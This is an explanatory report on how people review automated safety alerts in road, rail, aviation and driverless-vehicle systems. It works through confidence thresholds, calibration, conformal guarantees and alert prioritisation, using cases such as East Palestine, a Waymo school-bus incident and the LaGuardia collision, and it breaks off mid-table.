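# Human review of AI safety alerts in transport: confidence thresholds, response times and accountability

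## How an alert reaches a person, and what the person decides

An alert is an automatic detector's message to a person that something may be unsafe. The reviewer is whoever checks the alert and decides what happens next, whether their job title is operator, analyst or agent. Motorways, railways, airports and driverless-vehicle fleets all use these detectors, and their reviewers decide whether to close a lane, stop a train or let a vehicle carry on. Some detectors apply machine learning to camera images, while others are radar units or temperature sensors that follow fixed rules. Much of the documented experience of human review comes from the simpler, fixed-rule detectors.

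### One alert, from sensor to action

A car breaks down in a running lane of an English motorway that has no hard shoulder. A radar unit beside the road monitors traffic in both directions and registers that the car has stopped, typically within 20 seconds according to Highways England's *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*. (Highways England, the state-owned company that runs the country's motorways, has since become National Highways.)

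*Stopped vehicle detection and reporting* (Huisken, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021) describes how control room operators handle an alert. An alarm sounds, in case the operator has stepped away from the desk, and a new row flashes in a list of alerts. The row gives the location by a name the operator knows, shows whether the vehicle is in a live lane or an emergency refuge area, and comes with a list of the nearest cameras. The operator picks a camera and checks for the vehicle. If it is there, the operator sets the signals and starts the recovery, which can mean closing lanes and sending out a traffic officer (National Highways, *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*). Finally, the operator updates the status of the alert.

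That chain has seven steps: detection, score, threshold, queue, review, action and record. A sensor does the detecting. The score is a number showing how likely the finding is to be real; simpler systems use a plain reading, such as a temperature. The threshold is the score or reading at which the system treats a finding differently, for instance by raising an alert instead of staying silent. In a trial of camera-based detection on English motorways, which Huisken and colleagues also describe, software measured the average speed and number of vehicles in each zone of the picture and raised an alert when those values crossed set limits. In a refuge area, it raised an alert for any object.

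Software can also briefly hold back a finding to check it. Huisken and colleagues divide the time to detect into three parts (first detection, processing and verification, and reporting) and point out that more verification should reduce false alerts but delay reporting.

The alert then joins a queue, since the operator may be busy. In one dataset from an English motorway, stopped-vehicle alerts averaged about three per kilometre of carriageway per day. At that rate, 100 kilometres of carriageway produce an alert roughly every five minutes, though they may arrive unevenly. The operator reviews the alert by looking through the camera, and can act by setting a signal or sending a traffic officer. Someone can later study whatever record remains.

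Without automatic detection, a report of a stopped vehicle takes a longer route to the road operator. CEDR, the Conference of European Directors of Roads, found that such reports arrive through a complicated mix of contact methods, procedures and technologies. Huisken and colleagues give a British example from 2021, the automatic emergency call that some cars place through a subscription service. The service centre passed the details to the national emergency line by voice, each leg of the call took seven minutes on average, and the road operator learned of the incident only through a police control room.

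### Three ways to arrange the work

The motorway operator has an advantage because a radar finds the car and a camera confirms it, which gives the reviewer a second, largely independent view of the same spot.

Freight railways in the United States place hot box detectors along the track to measure the temperature of wheel bearings as trains pass. Readings from a railway's whole network go to one monitoring desk, where an analyst uses them to decide whether to message a train crew about a warm bearing. A failed bearing on the 23rd car of a Norfolk Southern freight train caused the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023, according to *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) by the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator.

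In remote assistance, a driverless vehicle sends a request to a person elsewhere, who answers while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities, and its *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual pattern, where the vehicle's software may request that an agent identify the lane the cones are meant to close. The agent can look through the vehicle's cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the software has perceived, and rewind the footage. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help. The agents do not monitor the fleet. They answer requests, and the software can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

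On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle's software sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes the incident. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it released the notice in March. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus, which suggests that drivers at the scene misread or ignored its signals too.

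### Live review and later review

The agent's answer in Austin was live review because the hazard was still present and the decision could still change what happened. Delay in live review can cause harm. For example, a car in a dark motorway lane is in danger until the operator closes the lane. The NTSB's inquiry into the same few moments in Austin is later review, which relies on recordings and can take months. An extra week of inquiry won't injure anyone on that street, but it may delay a remedy that other streets need.

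Companies also run their own reviews afterwards. Gerardo Interiano, a senior vice president at the driverless-truck company Aurora, described its practice in a reply to Senator Edward Markey, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). He writes that recording starts as soon as a specialist opens the remote-assistance tool, and that the session is linked to that person's user ID. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product and internal policies. If a crash happens during an active session, the company's safety organisation analyses it separately.

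Live review and later review should be judged by different standards. Speed matters a great deal in live review but little in later review, which should be thorough. Later review must also look for hazards that raised no alert, because live reviewers never see them.

Faults that recur after a repair also tend to be found this way. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, later opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the new software had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo responded that it had improved the vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations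 since March 2026.

### The four outcomes

Each time a detector scans a stretch of road or a passing wheel, a hazard is either present or absent, and the detector either raises an alert or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. This table gives numbers for an imaginary detector and 100,000 scans, of which 100 show a real hazard.

| | Real hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True alert: 95 | False alert: 999 |
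| No alert | Missed event: 5 | Correct silence: 98,901 |

In the table, the detection rate is the share of real events for which the detector raises an alert, here 95 out of 100. The false-alert share is the share of alerts that match no real event, here 999 out of 1,094. A detector can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other because the detection rate is calculated from the column of real hazards and the false-alert share from the row of alerts.

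Road authorities specify both how many incidents a system must detect and how many of its alerts may be false. The English specification that Huisken and colleagues quote requires systems to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles on open motorways, with fewer than 15% of alerts being false. An alert counts as false if it places the vehicle on the wrong carriageway or more than 25 metres from its actual position. This is sensible, because the operator would then search the wrong stretch of road. The Dutch standard for tunnels is much stricter. It requires systems to report at least 99.9% of incidents and at least 99% of reports to be valid. The Flemish road authority dropped formal requirements because, in its experience, systems could not meet them.

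Counting missed events requires a second record of what happened. In the open-road camera trial, the evaluators sorted alerts into true alerts, false alerts and alerts that a technical fault in the video stream may have caused. These categories exclude any car that raised no alert. A separate trial in the Southwick Hill Tunnel in Sussex used additional, independent cameras for verification, so it could report that the system had detected 187 incidents and missed one.

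A missed event is a real hazard that drew no action in time, whatever the reason, so the term covers more than the detector's failures. The alert may have sat in the queue too long, or the reviewer may have dismissed it. In Austin, detection succeeded, in that the vehicle stopped and sent the correct question, but the vehicle still passed the bus. Operators on English motorways can also suppress alerts for a chosen section of carriageway to avoid false ones, and the system will then not alert anyone to a real breakdown there.

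### Why rare hazards make most alerts false

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts from the detector in the table are real, or about 9%, even though it catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags just 1% of harmless scans.

The reason is the size of the two groups. Hazards turn up in 1 scan out of 1,000, so for each hazard there are 999 harmless scans, and 1% of 999 is about ten. The reviewer therefore sees ten or eleven false alerts for every true one. In general, if p is the share of scans with a real hazard, d the detection rate and f the share of harmless scans that the detector wrongly flags, then

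share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

and with p = 0.001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.01 this comes to 0.00095 / 0.01094, or 8.7%.

Lowering f, the rate of wrong flags, raises the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more hazards does. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless scans instead of 1%, about half of its alerts would be real, up from 8.7%. If it caught every hazard but still wrongly flagged 1% of harmless scans, the share would rise only to 9.1%. To meet the English specification with hazards this rare, it could wrongly flag only about one in every 6,000 harmless scans.

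The false-alert share measured on one road is a poor guide to another, because it generally depends on how often real hazards occur. Huisken and colleagues prefer it to a count of false alerts per day because, they say, it does not depend on the amount of traffic or on how often vehicles stop. That would be true if false alerts rose and fell together with real ones. But the causes found in the camera trial included sun glare, dirt on the lens, road markings and patches of water, none of which becomes rarer when fewer cars break down. If the imaginary detector were moved to a road where 1 scan in 100 shows a hazard, its false-alert share would fall from 91% to 51% with no change to the machine.

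In the same camera trial, 93.7% of the stopped-vehicle alerts were correct, largely, it seems, because stopped vehicles are not rare. More than half of the correct alerts were for vehicles in emergency refuge areas, and most of the rest were for vehicles on hard shoulders or road maintenance vehicles. Single vehicles stopped in live lanes made up 3.7% of the correct alerts, so an operator who cares mainly about live lanes would have found roughly one such case in every 29 alerts. Even when few alerts are false, a reviewer may spend most of the day on ones that need no urgent action.

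The reviewer filters out false alerts before anyone acts on them. This is easier than searching every scan, because about 1 in 12 alerts is a real hazard, compared with 1 in 1,000 scans. Suppose the reviewer, like the detector, recognises 95% of the real hazards and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alerts. For every 100,000 scans, about 90 real hazards and 10 false ones then go forward to action, so 90% of the actions are justified. But the reviewer also dismisses about five real hazards, in addition to the five the detector missed. These figures depend on the reviewer and the detector making unrelated mistakes, which is plausible when a camera is used to check a radar alert, but much less so when the reviewer looks at the same sun-struck picture that misled the software.

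### Three choices that depend on one another

Whoever sets up human review of AI safety alerts has to decide how many alerts to send to reviewers, how quickly they must respond, and who is accountable for the result. These decisions are connected, though they can seem like separate matters for engineers, operations managers and lawyers.

Confidence thresholds and response times are hard to set separately. At 30 seconds per check, the 1,094 alerts in the example take one person about nine hours to review. A higher threshold would shorten that, but it would also filter out some of the 95 real hazards. If the company keeps the same number of alerts and demands quicker answers, it must put more people on duty or accept hastier judgements. The harm a slow answer can do depends on what the machine does in the meantime. According to Interiano, Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no specialist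 responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car stopped in a motorway lane cannot do this.

Responsibility depends on how the confidence threshold and response time were set. A recording with a user ID attached makes it easy to find the person who gave the wrong answer, but it is harder to trace who decided how many alerts that person would face and how long they could spend on each. FRA concluded that the monitoring desk's staffing and its procedures for using detector readings and passing them on to train crews may have contributed to the East Palestine accident. An analyst on shift would ordinarily have had little say in either.

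## Confidence thresholds: which detections go to a reviewer

A detector on a busy road can produce more findings than people could review, so software sorts them first. In the simplest arrangement, the software compares each finding's confidence score with two thresholds. It dismisses findings below the lower threshold and acts straight away on those above the upper one, for example by setting a warning signal. Findings between the two fall in the review band and go to a person.

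Where the thresholds belong depends on what mistakes cost and how good the reviewer is.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that a finding is real. A missed hazard costs M, a needless action costs F and one review costs R. (M is the harm of a miss over and above the cost of the action that would have prevented it.) Assume for now that the reviewer answers instantly and is always right. On average,

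- dismissing the finding costs p × M
- acting on it costs (1 − p) × F
- reviewing it costs R

Review has a lower expected loss than dismissal when p is above the first threshold, R/M, and a lower expected loss than automatic action when p is below the second, 1 − R/F.

Suppose M is 10,000, F is 100 and R is 2. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. The lower threshold is 2/10,000, or 0.0002, and the upper one is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. A person would therefore check every finding that the software gives a more than 0.02% but less than 98% chance of being real.

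Without reviewers, the software would have to choose between dismissing and acting. Those two have the same expected loss when p = F/(M + F), which is about 0.0099, so a 1% chance of a real hazard would be enough to justify action. Reviewers catch hazards below that point that the software would have dismissed, and prevent needless actions above it. A perfect reviewer remains worth having for some values of p until R reaches about 99 units, nearly as much as the loss from a needless action (F). In practice R rises as the queue grows, so the band of detections sent to reviewers should narrow at busy times.

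### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of real hazards and wrongly confirms 2% of false ones. These rates are illustrative too; how often real reviewers err is a separate question of evidence. Call the two rates m and k. A review then costs

R + p × m × M + (1 − p) × k × F = 2 + 1,000p + 2(1 − p) = 4 + 998p

and comparing this with the costs of dismissing and acting gives new thresholds:

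lower = (R + kF) / ((1 − m)M + kF) = 4 / 9,002, or about 0.0004

upper = ((1 − k)F − R) / ((1 − k)F + mM) = 96 / 1,098, or about 0.087

The upper threshold has dropped from 0.98 to below 0.09. If a detection has an even chance of being real, acting on it carries an average loss of 50 units, because half of such actions are needless. Sending it to this reviewer carries an average loss of 503 units, nearly all of it from the one in ten real hazards that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. When misses are very harmful and reviewers are fallible, the system should act without waiting for review at a much lower confidence than the first calculation suggested.

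In the next table, only the share of real hazards that the reviewer dismisses changes. The reviewer still confirms 2% of false findings.

| Real hazards the reviewer dismisses | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.0004 | 0.087 |

The lower threshold depends very little on the reviewer's accuracy, since even a careless review is much better than ignoring the finding. The upper threshold is very sensitive to it. Even a reviewer who misses only 1% of real hazards should not be asked about findings that are more likely real than not.

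The imaginary detector described earlier, whose 1,094 alerts include 95 real hazards, falls almost on the boundary between review and immediate action. A typical alert has an 8.7% chance of being real, so review costs 90.7 units and immediate action costs 91.3. A company could defend either choice, and small changes in the reviewer's accuracy would determine which costs less.

Delay has much the same effect as reviewer error. If 10% of real hazards cause harm before the reviewer answers the alert, the upper threshold is about 0.089 even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A person can still review the alert after the system acts. For example, an operator can check the camera after the system has set a signal, and clear the signal if the road is empty. This shortens needless actions and reduces the disruption they cause, which lowers the upper threshold further.

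This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a needless action costs 100 units, but some actions, such as a sudden stop in fast traffic, can be dangerous. If the cost were 1,000 units, the upper threshold would be 0.49 and the reviewer would get a much larger share of the findings. The second is that the reviewer misses 10% of real hazards whatever the score. High-scoring hazards may also be easier for people to recognise, in which case the review band should extend above 0.087.

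### The reject option

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer, now called the reject option, is more than fifty years old. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases and how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. When the rejected case goes to a person, researchers often call this deferral.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a two-class case in which every wrong answer costs 1 and every rejection costs c. The classifier rejects a case if p lies between c and 1 − c. This is the rule above with M and F both equal to 1 and R equal to c. If c is 0.2, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. It is symmetrical because both kinds of mistake cost the same. Their costs are rarely equal in safety work, which is why the illustrative band is so close to zero.

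Chow's rule does not require an exact probability for every case. With c at 0.2, cases scored 0.88 and 0.96 are handled the same way. An error in the score does harm only when it moves a case across a threshold.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied the rule with unequal costs outside transport. Their classifier used weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. In their main scenario, which is also illustrative, a missed warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction when that chance exceeds 33%.

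They then compared two ways of estimating that chance. Chow's rule, which uses the classifier's own confidence, cost 0.416 units a day and sent 31% of days to review. A second model, which combined six kinds of signal such as disagreement between classifiers and distance from the training data, ranked the errors slightly better but cost 0.567 units a day and sent 44% of days to review. Yu and colleagues point out that it had to estimate risks near the 1% threshold from only 1,195 examples. A more elaborate measure of uncertainty doesn't necessarily lead to better choices about which cases to review, at least where the threshold is very low.

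Yu and colleagues also showed that a reviewer raises the accuracy of the whole system only by being more accurate than the classifier on the cases handed over. For one set of these cases, the break-even accuracy was about 93%, which is demanding when the set includes many of the hard cases. However, accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a reviewer below that figure could still reduce harm by catching the most harmful misses.

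Transport operators will find little ready-made advice on where to set the two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) says practical guidance is still lacking, despite a large body of theory.

### Why a raw score misleads

All of these formulas need p to be a true probability, and a detector's raw score often isn't one. A neural network outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that doesn't guarantee that 70% of the findings it scores 0.7 are real. A detector is calibrated if each score matches the proportion of findings with that score that are real. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of object.

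Calibration can also fail after a system goes into service. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used outside their training conditions, reports that researchers typically study calibration in familiar conditions and that it often fails in new ones. Scores may be too high or too low, and the error can differ by object type, size and region, so a threshold that suits cars in the near lane may be wrong for motorcycles in the far lane.

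*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several detectors in different weather and at night. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence scores and how often its detections are correct. One detector's error rose from 0.438 in clear weather to 0.579 at night, so its scores were useless as probabilities even in clear weather. Detectors in the YOLO family, a fast and widely used design, kept a low calibration error throughout.

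A detector can miss more objects even when its calibration error stays steady. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a YOLO detector's threshold on clear-day driving images so that it would miss no more than 20% of labelled objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. A new threshold for night images restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, more than any reviewer could work through. That count covers every kind of labelled object, most of which are not hazards, so a system looking only for stopped vehicles would produce fewer. Even then, lowering the threshold recovers only objects that the camera captured well enough for the detector to score.

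Calibration, like the false-alert share, depends on how common hazards are. If engineers calibrate a detector on a road where 1 scan in 100 shows a hazard and then move it to one where 1 in 1,000 does, a finding that scores 0.3 has only about a 4% chance of being real. With the fallible reviewer described above, the system would act on that finding automatically when it should send it to the reviewer.

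Objects that are new to the detector are harder to handle. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A dark patch that could be a shadow or a tyre is ambiguous and should get a middling score. Spilled cargo unlike anything in the training data is novel, and its score may fall anywhere in the range. Broken sensors can also produce novel inputs. The paper describes a separate filter that compares each input with the training data and rejects any that differ too much before they reach the classifier.

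Yu and colleagues built a check into their system that measured how far each day's data lay from the training data. For anything beyond the range of 95% of the training data, the system treated the chance of error as at least one half. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Sending everything to review gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were assumed to be perfect and unlimited in number. Such a check can show an operator that a detector is working with data too unlike its training data to be reliable, but it may produce more alerts than the staff can handle.

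### Checking and correcting the scores

To check calibration, engineers collect a sample of findings, independently establish which were real, and group them by score. They then compare each group's average score with the share of its findings that were real. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of findings in each group. Here is an invented sample of 10,000 findings.

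| Group | Findings | Average score | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 9,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Middle scores | 800 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| High scores | 200 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The expected calibration error is an average over all scores, so a low value can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Here it is about 0.005, and most of that comes from the high scores, which are 20 percentage points too high. This does no harm under the fallible-reviewer thresholds, because the system should act at both 0.70 and 0.90. The low scores are off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but that error lets through nine real hazards, which cost 10,000 units each, or 90,000 in total. Sending all 9,000 low-scoring findings to the fallible reviewer would have cost about 45,000. Engineers should therefore check calibration close to each threshold.

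Near the lower threshold, this takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 5,000 dismissed findings are real, someone would have to check about 15,000 of them at random and find no real hazards. Each set of conditions needs its own sample of that size, because a sample from dry summer days is weak evidence about fog.

Simple methods can correct the scores. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output by a single number, chosen so that the scores match the outcomes in a labelled sample. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw score to probability, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. All three keep the findings in essentially the same order, so they cannot move a real hazard above harmless findings that scored higher.

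*Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that temperature scaling assumes labelled data from the same conditions in which the detector will work. An operator lacks such data when a new camera is installed or the first snow falls. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still reduced the detector's accuracy in locating objects.

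Taylor and colleagues propose a control in which the user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system then keeps any finding whose calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With the illustrative values of M and F above, λ is M/F, or 100, so the cut-off is 1/101, or about 0.0099, the same probability at which a system without reviewers should start to act. A safety manager can argue about λ in plain terms, which is difficult with a raw score. Tests of the control's performance in bad weather were still at the planning stage.

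### Guarantees from conformal methods

Much recent work tries to guarantee an error rate without assuming that the model's confidence scores are accurate. Conformal prediction uses a trained model's errors on a separate set of labelled examples to decide how cautious the model should be on new ones. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to object detectors, and the first step of its method sets the confidence threshold.

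Taylor and colleagues used that first step. For each possible threshold, they calculated the average share of objects missed per image in a set of n labelled images. Call that average r, and call the largest acceptable share α. They then chose the highest threshold that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) × r + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra terms are a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the average share missed in the sample must be 19.2% or less. A limit of 0.1%, which would correspond to the Dutch tunnel standard's 99.9% detection, requires at least 999 labelled images. With exactly 999, the detector must not have missed any object in them. If the detector never gives some objects a score, no threshold will meet a limit this strict.

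The guarantee holds if the labelled images and the new ones are exchangeable, roughly as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. Weather breaks this assumption because fog lasts for hours, and every image taken during that time is foggy. Taylor and colleagues tested a detector on real photographs of bad weather. With one threshold for all weather conditions, it missed 25% of objects in fog, above the limit of 20%. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate at about 19% in each, with between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds requires the system to identify the weather, and their camera-based weather estimators failed to single out fog.

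The guarantee is an average and does not extend to subgroups, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions, so a detector could meet its overall limit and still miss most motorcycles. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee also fails when the mix of cases changes, though engineers can reweight the labelled examples if they know the new mix in advance. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested machines in unfamiliar conditions, where the standard method and a version designed to withstand change both fell short of their 90% target in nearly all cases.

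Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, had more success with a method that gave tighter intervals without losing coverage across three driving datasets, including a test on data from a different source. But these intervals describe where an object's edges lie, which matters less to a reviewer than whether the detector found the object at all.

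Conformal methods seem most useful to a road or rail operator for setting thresholds systematically in conditions it has already sampled and can recognise. They offer much less on the first night of an unusual storm, when a reviewer would most want a guarantee.

### Below the lower threshold

Reviewers correct many of the mistakes in the review band. Mistakes above the upper threshold usually become obvious because somebody has to deal with a needless action. A wrong dismissal goes unnoticed unless the hazard causes harm or someone reports it.

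According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), social media companies commonly use two thresholds to decide which posts to remove, leave up or send to moderators. Only posts that score between the thresholds get a human label, so the software is later trained only on doubtful cases, and a high-confidence mistake can persist indefinitely. Lykouris and Weng propose sending reviewers some additional posts purely because their labels would improve later decisions, with no more than one such post waiting at a time. A transport operator could similarly have reviewers check a random sample of dismissed findings, at a cost of R each.

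*AI-assisted rail defect verification with human-in-the loop assurance* (2026), written by the supplier, NCS, describes a system that looks for track defects in video from cameras mounted on trains. Deep-learning models flag possible defects. The system applies what NCS calls "rule-based remediation" to low-confidence detections and sends prioritised anomalies to people for verification. Inspectors' verdicts are then used to improve the models. Based on a trial in a controlled environment with live and recorded footage, NCS claims more than 85% accuracy across at least 25 types of defect and a significant reduction in unnecessary manual reviews.

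The account gives no threshold values and no count of missed defects, and that count cannot be worked out from an accuracy figure alone. NCS also states that people approve all safety-critical decisions. That can be true only if leaving a doubtful piece of track out of a person's queue does not count as a safety-critical decision. Whoever writes the rules for low-confidence detections is in effect setting a lower threshold, and a buyer should ask which detections those rules discard.

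### The missing alert at LaGuardia

A safety system can have evidence of a hazard and still raise no alert, as a collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport shows. Late on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing on runway 4, killing both pilots and injuring 39 people. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events, but all of its findings are subject to change, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

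LaGuardia's surface-surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with signals from transponders, the radio devices that identify a vehicle and report its position. It shows tower controllers the aircraft and vehicles, and is supposed to sound an alert if it predicts a conflict on a runway. It needs enough confidence in an object's track, or path, before it can predict where the object is going, although it is not a machine-learning detector with a score between 0 and 1.

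Seven emergency vehicles on their way to another aircraft were waiting close together on a taxiway. None had a transponder. The radar picked them up intermittently, and their returns kept merging and separating, so the system was "unable to establish high-confidence tracks", in the NTSB's words. The display showed two targets for the seven vehicles. Without a reliable track for the truck, ASDE-X could not relate the truck's path to the jet's, and it gave the controllers no audible or visual warning.

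The possible conflict fell below the lower of the two thresholds, so the system treated it as no conflict. The two targets on the display were some evidence that vehicles were there, but the system gave no alert, just as it would have if the taxiway had been empty. A message that tracking had become unreliable at that spot would have been a form of novelty rejection, but it might have appeared so often around groups of vehicles that controllers learned to ignore it.

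Red lights set into the taxiway, part of the same installation, did work. They came on 33 seconds before the collision, while the truck was still standing well short of the runway. ASDE-X switches these lights on when an aircraft approaches, so they relied on the jet's track, which was good, and not on the vehicles' tracks. The lights warn drivers directly, without waiting for a controller, but even an automatic warning depends on how people respond to it. The controller had cleared the truck to cross, and it drove on while the lights were still red. They went out about three seconds before the impact, as they are designed to do when a landing aircraft is about to reach the crossing.

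It is unclear how much difference an alert would have made. The controller cleared the truck to cross about 20 seconds before the collision and first told it to stop about 12 seconds before. To help, an alert would have had to come sufficiently before he reacted on his own. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, said investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The controller was also handling two radio frequencies while his colleague coordinated the emergency, and a government source later told CBS News that two other controllers had gone home early that night (*LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*).

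Letting the system raise alerts from weaker tracks could have produced false warnings whenever vehicles bunched together. Transponders avoid that trade-off, because a truck that broadcasts its own position gives the system a track it can use without changing any threshold. In May 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, urged airports with this kind of surveillance to put transponders on their vehicles, according to the Inquirer. After the collision it sped up grants for this equipment, and Tucson's airport received a quarter of a million dollars for vehicle transmitters, as Smith reported in *Tucson International getting gear to improve runway safety*.

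## Alert priority: what the reviewer opens first

Confidence thresholds determine which findings reach a reviewer, but several alerts can arrive at once and the reviewer can open only one at a time. If nobody opens an alert, the effect is the same as if the software had dismissed the finding.

Sorting alerts by confidence score is the simplest method, but it can put a minor fault above a possible derailment. Suppose two alerts reach a railway monitoring desk at the same moment. One shows a 90% chance that a wagon has a sticking door, which will cause a loss of 50 units if nobody fixes it by the evening. The other shows a 20% chance that an overheating bearing will derail a train in ten minutes, causing a loss of 10,000 units. Sorting by confidence puts the door first, although its average loss is 45 units and the bearing's is 2,000.

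If ten minutes remain, a review takes five and the train needs three to stop, the reviewer has to open the bearing alert within two minutes. A reviewer who starts with the door alert will reach the bearing alert too late. Starting with the bearing alert delays the door repair by five minutes, which does almost no harm.

Multiplying probability by severity ranks that pair correctly, but it can also fail. Suppose the derailment is three hours away, and the other alert shows a 30% chance that a car is stuck on a level crossing with a train ten minutes away. If a collision there would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is only 300. The reviewer should still open the crossing alert first, because only the bearing alert can safely wait five minutes. A sensible ranking therefore accounts for how likely the hazard is, how much harm it would do and how soon.

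### Cost of delay per minute of review

Reviews also differ in length, and a long one holds up everything behind it. Take two alerts, A and B. Each minute that A waits costs a, and each minute that B waits costs b. Reviewing A takes s minutes and reviewing B takes t. Opening A first makes B wait s minutes, which costs b × s. Opening B first makes A wait t minutes, which costs a × t. A should go first if b × s is less than a × t, or in other words if

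a / s > b / t

The reviewer should therefore divide the harm from each minute of delay by the number of minutes the review would take, and open the alert with the highest result first. Operations researchers call this the cμ rule, where c is the harm from a minute's delay and μ is the number of such reviews a person could finish in a minute.

The next table applies the rule to three invented alerts, assuming that the harm, if it occurs, is equally likely at any moment in the period shown.

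| Alert | Chance real | Harm | Period | Cost of a minute's delay | Review time | Cost of delay per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the line | 5% | 10,000 | 20 minutes | 25 | 15 seconds | 100 |
| Overheating bearing | 20% | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 4 minutes | 50 |
| Sticking door | 90% | 50 | 8 hours | 0.09 | 1 minute | 0.09 |

The reviewer opens the alert about the object on the line first, even though the penalty per minute of delay is eight times higher for the bearing alert. Checking a camera resolves the object alert in 15 seconds, and that delay adds a penalty of 50 units to the bearing alert. Reviewing the bearing alert first would take four minutes and add a penalty of 100 units to the object alert.

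The rule assumes that each minute of waiting does the same harm. This is not true of an alert with a hard deadline, because all the harm comes from missing the deadline. Software that uses the rule should therefore also check whether any alert is about to miss its deadline.

Its other weakness is that the reviewer may never open low-priority alerts. If urgent alerts arrive as fast as the reviewer can clear them, the door alert stays at the bottom of the list all day, along with everything else the software has ranked low, rightly or wrongly. Operators can raise an alert's rank as it waits, set a maximum wait after which it goes to a second person, or reserve a small part of each reviewer's time for the bottom of the list. All of these delay some urgent alerts slightly, which seems acceptable when the ranking is uncertain.

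Few control rooms could quantify every cost in that table, so most would have to sort alerts into a few classes and rank those classes in advance. Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk worked this way in February 2023.

### The alert from Salem

Freight train 32N had 149 cars, 20 of them tank cars placarded for hazardous materials, when it crossed Ohio on the evening of 3 February. The hot box detectors on its route compared each bearing's temperature with the surrounding air temperature. A sound bearing normally runs 20 to 25°F hotter than the air, according to FRA.

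The railroad's system produced two broad kinds of alert. An absolute alert (called "critical" in most of the industry) went by radio to the train crew and also to the monitoring desk. Every other alert went only to the desk, so the crew heard of it only if the analyst, or someone the analyst had told, contacted them. The triggers and duties below combine FRA's account with the NTSB's preliminary report, *Norfolk Southern Railway Train Derailment with Subsequent Hazardous Material Release and Fires* (2023).

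| Alert | Trigger | Sent to | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | More than 200°F above the air | Crew and desk | Take the car out of the train |
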